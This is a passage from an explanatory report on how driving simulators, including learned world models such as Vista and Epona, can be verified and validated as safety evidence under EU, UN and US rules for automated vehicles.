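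## What makes a simulation result acceptable as safety evidence

Comparing simulation with real driving produces numbers, such as Xiaomi's correlation of −0.88, but someone still has to decide whether a number is good enough. Engineers assess a simulator in three steps. Verification checks that the software does what its designers specified. Validation measures how closely its results match reality for the intended use. Accreditation is the formal decision to accept the simulator for that use, made by whoever has to rely on the results.

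For example, an engineer can verify a program that uses the Intelligent Driver Model by checking that it brakes at 5.1 m/s² in the earlier example. Validation would compare that figure with how hard real drivers brake in the same situation. With the same code and measurements, a road authority might accept the model for predicting traffic jams, while a safety assessor might reject it for testing cut-ins because its simulated drivers brake harder than people do.

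Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for consumers, accepts some very simple simulators. Its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* allows manufacturers to assume perfect perception and simplify the vehicle's motion, as long as the model keeps the characteristics that matter for the test. A simulator that assumes perfect perception can show whether the software brakes in time for a pedestrian it has detected, but not whether the camera would have missed the pedestrian.

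The decision should therefore come with a validity envelope that states the conditions under which the simulation has been checked, such as dry motorways in daylight, rollouts of up to 20 seconds and departures of up to 4 metres from a recorded path. The envelope may be narrower than the ODD. If the ODD includes snow but the envelope does not, the developer needs other evidence of safety in snow.

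### What the EU asks of a virtual toolchain

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two points or park themselves. A manufacturer that uses simulation must show that its virtual toolchain, the combination of simulation tools, is credible. The assessment must also define the limits within which the toolchain can support approval.

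The manufacturer records its evidence in a "simulation handbook", which has to cover the following:

- **Versions:** The manufacturer stores every version that produced data for certification and can trace each result to its version and settings.
- **People:** The teams that validate and use the simulator have suitable training.
- **Data:** The handbook describes the validation data and shows that they cover the functions being simulated.
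- **Assumptions:** The manufacturer explains the simulator's limitations and justifies the difference from reality that it tolerates.
- **Verification:** Engineers check the code, estimate numerical errors and find out which parameters affect the results most.
- **Validation:** Engineers compare simulated and real measurements, such as detection rates, positions over time or the moment of braking, against thresholds set in advance.
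- **Uncertainty:** The manufacturer calculates how errors in the inputs, parameters and structure of the models affect the results, and adds safety margins where necessary.

A safety margin for simulation error can change whether a run counts as a pass. If a simulated stopping distance could be wrong by 2 metres, a run in which the car stops 1.5 metres from a pedestrian should not count as a clear pass.

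The approval authority assesses the handbook and may carry out physical tests. The rules set no minimum accuracy, so the manufacturer proposes its own thresholds and has to convince the authority that they suit the test. This flexibility is understandable, since the same rules cover both steering and camera models, but it means two authorities could reach different decisions about similar evidence. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), which compares five credibility frameworks, describes the EU rules as general and qualitative. It calls for less reliance on declarations and more on evidence that others can verify.

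*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the simulation rules unchanged. It allows self-parking vehicles to be registered in unlimited numbers, while other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year.

### The UN rules and the position in the United States

The UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The agenda had two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is for a second group that includes the United States.

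Once Regulation No. 185 is adopted, countries have six months after the official notification to object, so it can't take effect before late December 2026.

The proposed GTR would require manufacturers to validate the ADS with virtual, track and real-world testing, write a safety case and monitor the vehicles after deployment, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an amendment proposed in June would also require them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Both texts grew out of guidelines that WP.29 endorsed in November 2024. Earlier that year, a proposal had already turned the guidelines into draft provisions on the credibility of a manufacturer's virtual testing.

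The details are not yet settled. In September, a UN working party was reviewing a revised document on how to interpret the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) describes a May workshop on using simulation more widely in vehicle regulations. The workshop's participants still had to agree on credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, which would make a requirement specific enough that a simulation could fail it.

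The United States has no equivalent of the EU's approval process. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. In January 2026, NHTSA published *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, which requested comments on the draft GTR, including its possible conflicts with US standards and its effect on innovation. Treaty members are expected to begin a national process for adopting a GTR, but a country that decides it cannot do so only has to explain why in writing. A UN vote therefore doesn't oblige a US developer to prove that its simulator is credible.

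Meanwhile, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that US regulators were still trying to ease regulations on manufacturers in the first half of the year. NHTSA has also asked to renew its incident reporting rules in a streamlined form. For now, a US developer largely decides for itself how much evidence its simulator needs.

### Which requirements a learned simulator can meet

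The EU's simulation rules apply to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain", so a manufacturer may submit a learned or generative simulator, but the rules do not mention such simulators or give specific guidance on how to assess them. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the UN texts refer to simulation toolchains in general. The agenda for a UN meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December includes end-to-end systems, which are driving policies rather than simulators.

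*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 white paper from the IEEE, an engineering association and standards body, describes world models as an emerging simulation technology. The white paper does not say when results from world models should count as evidence.

Learned simulators can meet some of the EU requirements as easily as hand-built ones:

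| EU requirement | Hand-built simulator | Reconstructed drive | Learned traffic or generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store each version | Save code and settings | Also save the fitted scene | Also save the trained network |
| Repeat a random run exactly | Fix the random numbers | Fix the random numbers in the traffic model | Fix the random numbers and control small computing differences |
| Compare with real measurements | Requires copying real scenes | Easy near the recorded path | Easy when a run starts from a recording |
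| Check the code against the model's specification | Possible for each formula | Possible for the rendering formula | Possible for the program, but no formula specifies how a driver should react |
| Find the most influential parameters | Vary headway, friction and so on | Vary camera positions and object paths | Vary the inputs, since single network weights have no clear meaning |
| Validate parts separately | Usually possible | Possible for images, traffic and vehicle motion | Difficult if one network generates everything |

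The regulation allows manufacturers to validate the subsystems, the integrated system or both, so a world model could qualify through tests of the whole system. However, such tests are harder to interpret. For example, if a simulated car brakes late because the generated road looks wet, and the traffic model also leaves it too much space, the two errors may cancel out in the tested scenes but not in others.

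Verification is a bigger obstacle for simulators that use neural networks. Under the EU rules, it should provide assurance that the simulator will not behave unrealistically for inputs that nobody can test. For a braking equation, an engineer can check the code and then rely on physics at speeds between and beyond the measured ones. Checking the code that runs a neural network gives no such assurance, because the network's behaviour comes from its training data. The developer has to compensate by testing more and limiting the simulator to a narrower range of conditions.

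Checking the code gives no such assurance for hand-built rules of human behaviour either.

### Five levels of evidence for a world model

Oefinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich propose a standard for generative world models. They argue that ordinary testing uses a trusted simulator to evaluate an untrusted policy, but a world model is itself untrusted, so it must pass its own tests before its results count. Their "admissibility ladder" has five levels, and a simulator must satisfy each one before moving to the next.

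| Level | What the simulator has to achieve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | Plausible, stable video | Scores such as FVD |
| L1: action-robust | Different ego actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Tests of whether the video follows the commanded manoeuvre |
| L2: envelope-declared | Valid reactions within stated conditions and a stated rollout length | A declared envelope, limited drift, and detection and refusal of unfamiliar inputs |
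| L3: failure-attributable | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure | Known signs of simulator failure and a procedure for separating the causes |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Policies that do well in simulation also do well in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real results within the envelope |

A video can pass L0 even if the car ignores every steering command. At L1 the car responds, but it might turn more sharply than a real car would. L2 is the first level that requires a comparison with real behaviour, and a verdict counts as safety evidence only at L4.

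The envelope at L2 is harder to define than for a hand-built simulator because it depends on which situations the training data contained. Those situations include the ego vehicle's actions, so the action-coverage gap also limits the envelope. Oefinger and colleagues suggest two ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. In conformal prediction, the developer scores how unusual each input is and sets a threshold using real examples held out from training. The other way is to run several separately trained models on the same scene and reject the result if they disagree. This can fail when all the models were trained on the same recordings, because they may make the same mistake.

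The final result also has to include refused runs. If a simulator refuses 2% of the test scenes and the policy passes all the others, the policy could still fail in up to 2% of all scenes. The refused scenes are probably more dangerous than average because they are unusual. The developer has to test them another way or exclude those conditions from the safety claim.

At L3, a developer needs a way to investigate each crash. For example, if a van vanished from the video just before the ego vehicle drove through its position, the simulator probably caused the failure. If the van stayed clearly visible and the policy did not brake, the policy is more likely at fault. Oefinger and colleagues propose calibrating such judgments against records of real failures, including disengagements, when automated driving ends unexpectedly or a safety driver takes over. They acknowledge that such data are scarce.

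### Better images and worse driving

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two public world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips from nuScenes, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left, starting or stopping. Each model received a commanded path and generated a video. A separate neural network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video.

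| Measure | Vista | Epona | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: FVD | 151.3 | 159.4 | Lower |
| L0: FVD variant more sensitive to motion faults | 51.6 | 86.1 | Lower |
| L0: realism of the ego vehicle's paths | 2.72 | 2.59 | Lower |
| L1: correct manoeuvre | 33% | 54% | Higher |
| L1: average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m | Lower |
| L1: final position within 3 m of the command | 8% | 28% | Higher |
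| L2: time before the average error exceeded 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s | Higher |

Vista had better video scores, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. A developer who chose by image quality would have picked the worse simulator for testing a policy. With 400 clips, the 95% intervals for correct manoeuvres are roughly 28% to 38% for Vista and 49% to 59% for Epona, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models met L1, which only requires doing better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. This is a low bar, since Epona met it while carrying out the wrong manoeuvre in nearly half the clips. Both models were poor at starting and stopping.

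It is less certain that Vista's video is better. Its FVD is only 5% lower, and Oefinger and colleagues give no margin of error, though the FVD variant shows a larger gap. As the researchers acknowledge, comparing two models can't establish how often image quality diverges from how well a model follows commands, but one clear case is enough to show that a good image score does not guarantee good driving.

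The 1.8-metre limit is half the width of a US lane, and the researchers chose it to keep the car's path in its lane. However, the limit applies to the average error over the whole period, so the final error can be larger. If the error grows steadily from zero, it ends at about twice the average. Epona's car could therefore be about 3.4 metres from its commanded position after 3.2 seconds. Some of that distance may be along the road instead of sideways, but 3.4 metres is enough to turn a near miss into a crash or the reverse.

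A time limit is also not enough to define the conditions under which a simulator is valid. The Munich limit of 1.6 seconds for Vista came from routine driving and does not carry over to accidents. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison test, Vista missed most real collisions even when it started half a second before impact.

Oefinger and colleagues list further weaknesses. The network that estimated the paths is off by 0.77 metres on average, even on real video. The researchers generated Epona's videos themselves but used published ones for Vista, so the two models did not receive their commands in exactly the same way. The models also differ in design, size and training data, and the experiment can't show which difference matters. Neither model reached L2, because the researchers did not compare the reactions with real ones or test whether the models could detect unfamiliar inputs.

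The ladder is also untested. Oefinger and colleagues derived it from reasoning and older standards, and they leave open whether the five levels are sufficient and in the right order. The order of the top levels is questionable because a developer can measure whether simulated and real rankings agree without being able to explain individual failures, as Xiaomi's comparison of six software versions shows. Such a result would be useful evidence for choosing between versions even if the simulator had not reached L3.

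### Can anyone measure the gap to reality?

Oefinger and colleagues argue that a generative model's sim-to-real gap is "immeasurable" because the model creates futures that were never recorded. Taken literally, this conflicts with L4, which requires a measured correlation with real results, and with published measurements. Zhu and colleagues compared a planner's decisions on real and generated images, and Xiaomi compared its world model with real driving. Sim2Val is weaker evidence against the claim because its road test used reconstructed drives.

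No real drive exists to compare with an invented rollout, such as a policy swerving around an elephant. The danger is assuming that the simulation error measured on ordinary streets also applies to the elephant scenario.

But a hand-built simulator has no recording of the elephant either. Its advantage is that engineers can check some of its parts separately and then combine them. For example, they can measure tyre grip on a track and use that value in a new scene, whereas a world model that generates everything together may provide no separate value for grip. This advantage is much smaller for the behaviour of drivers, pedestrians and animals than for physics.

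The results of hand-built simulators don't justify describing them as trusted "by construction", as Oefinger and colleagues do. In both the GoMentum Station and Munich tests, a hand-built simulator showed failures that did not occur in reality. Hand-built models also rarely reject unsuitable inputs. The bicycle model and the Intelligent Driver Model can produce impossible motion without warning, so neither would meet L2 without additional checks.

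The ladder's requirements would therefore be useful for every kind of simulator, including reconstructions. Oefinger and colleagues leave reconstructions out because developers can partly check the reconstructed images against the recording, but the traffic in a reconstruction needs checking too.

Checking each part would still not be enough. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* notes that all five frameworks it compares were designed for single models, and that nobody has yet worked out how to combine the credibility of individual models into an assessment of a whole toolchain. For example, the replanning delay when AlpaSim uses OmniDreams comes from the connection between the two programs, which might each pass their own tests.
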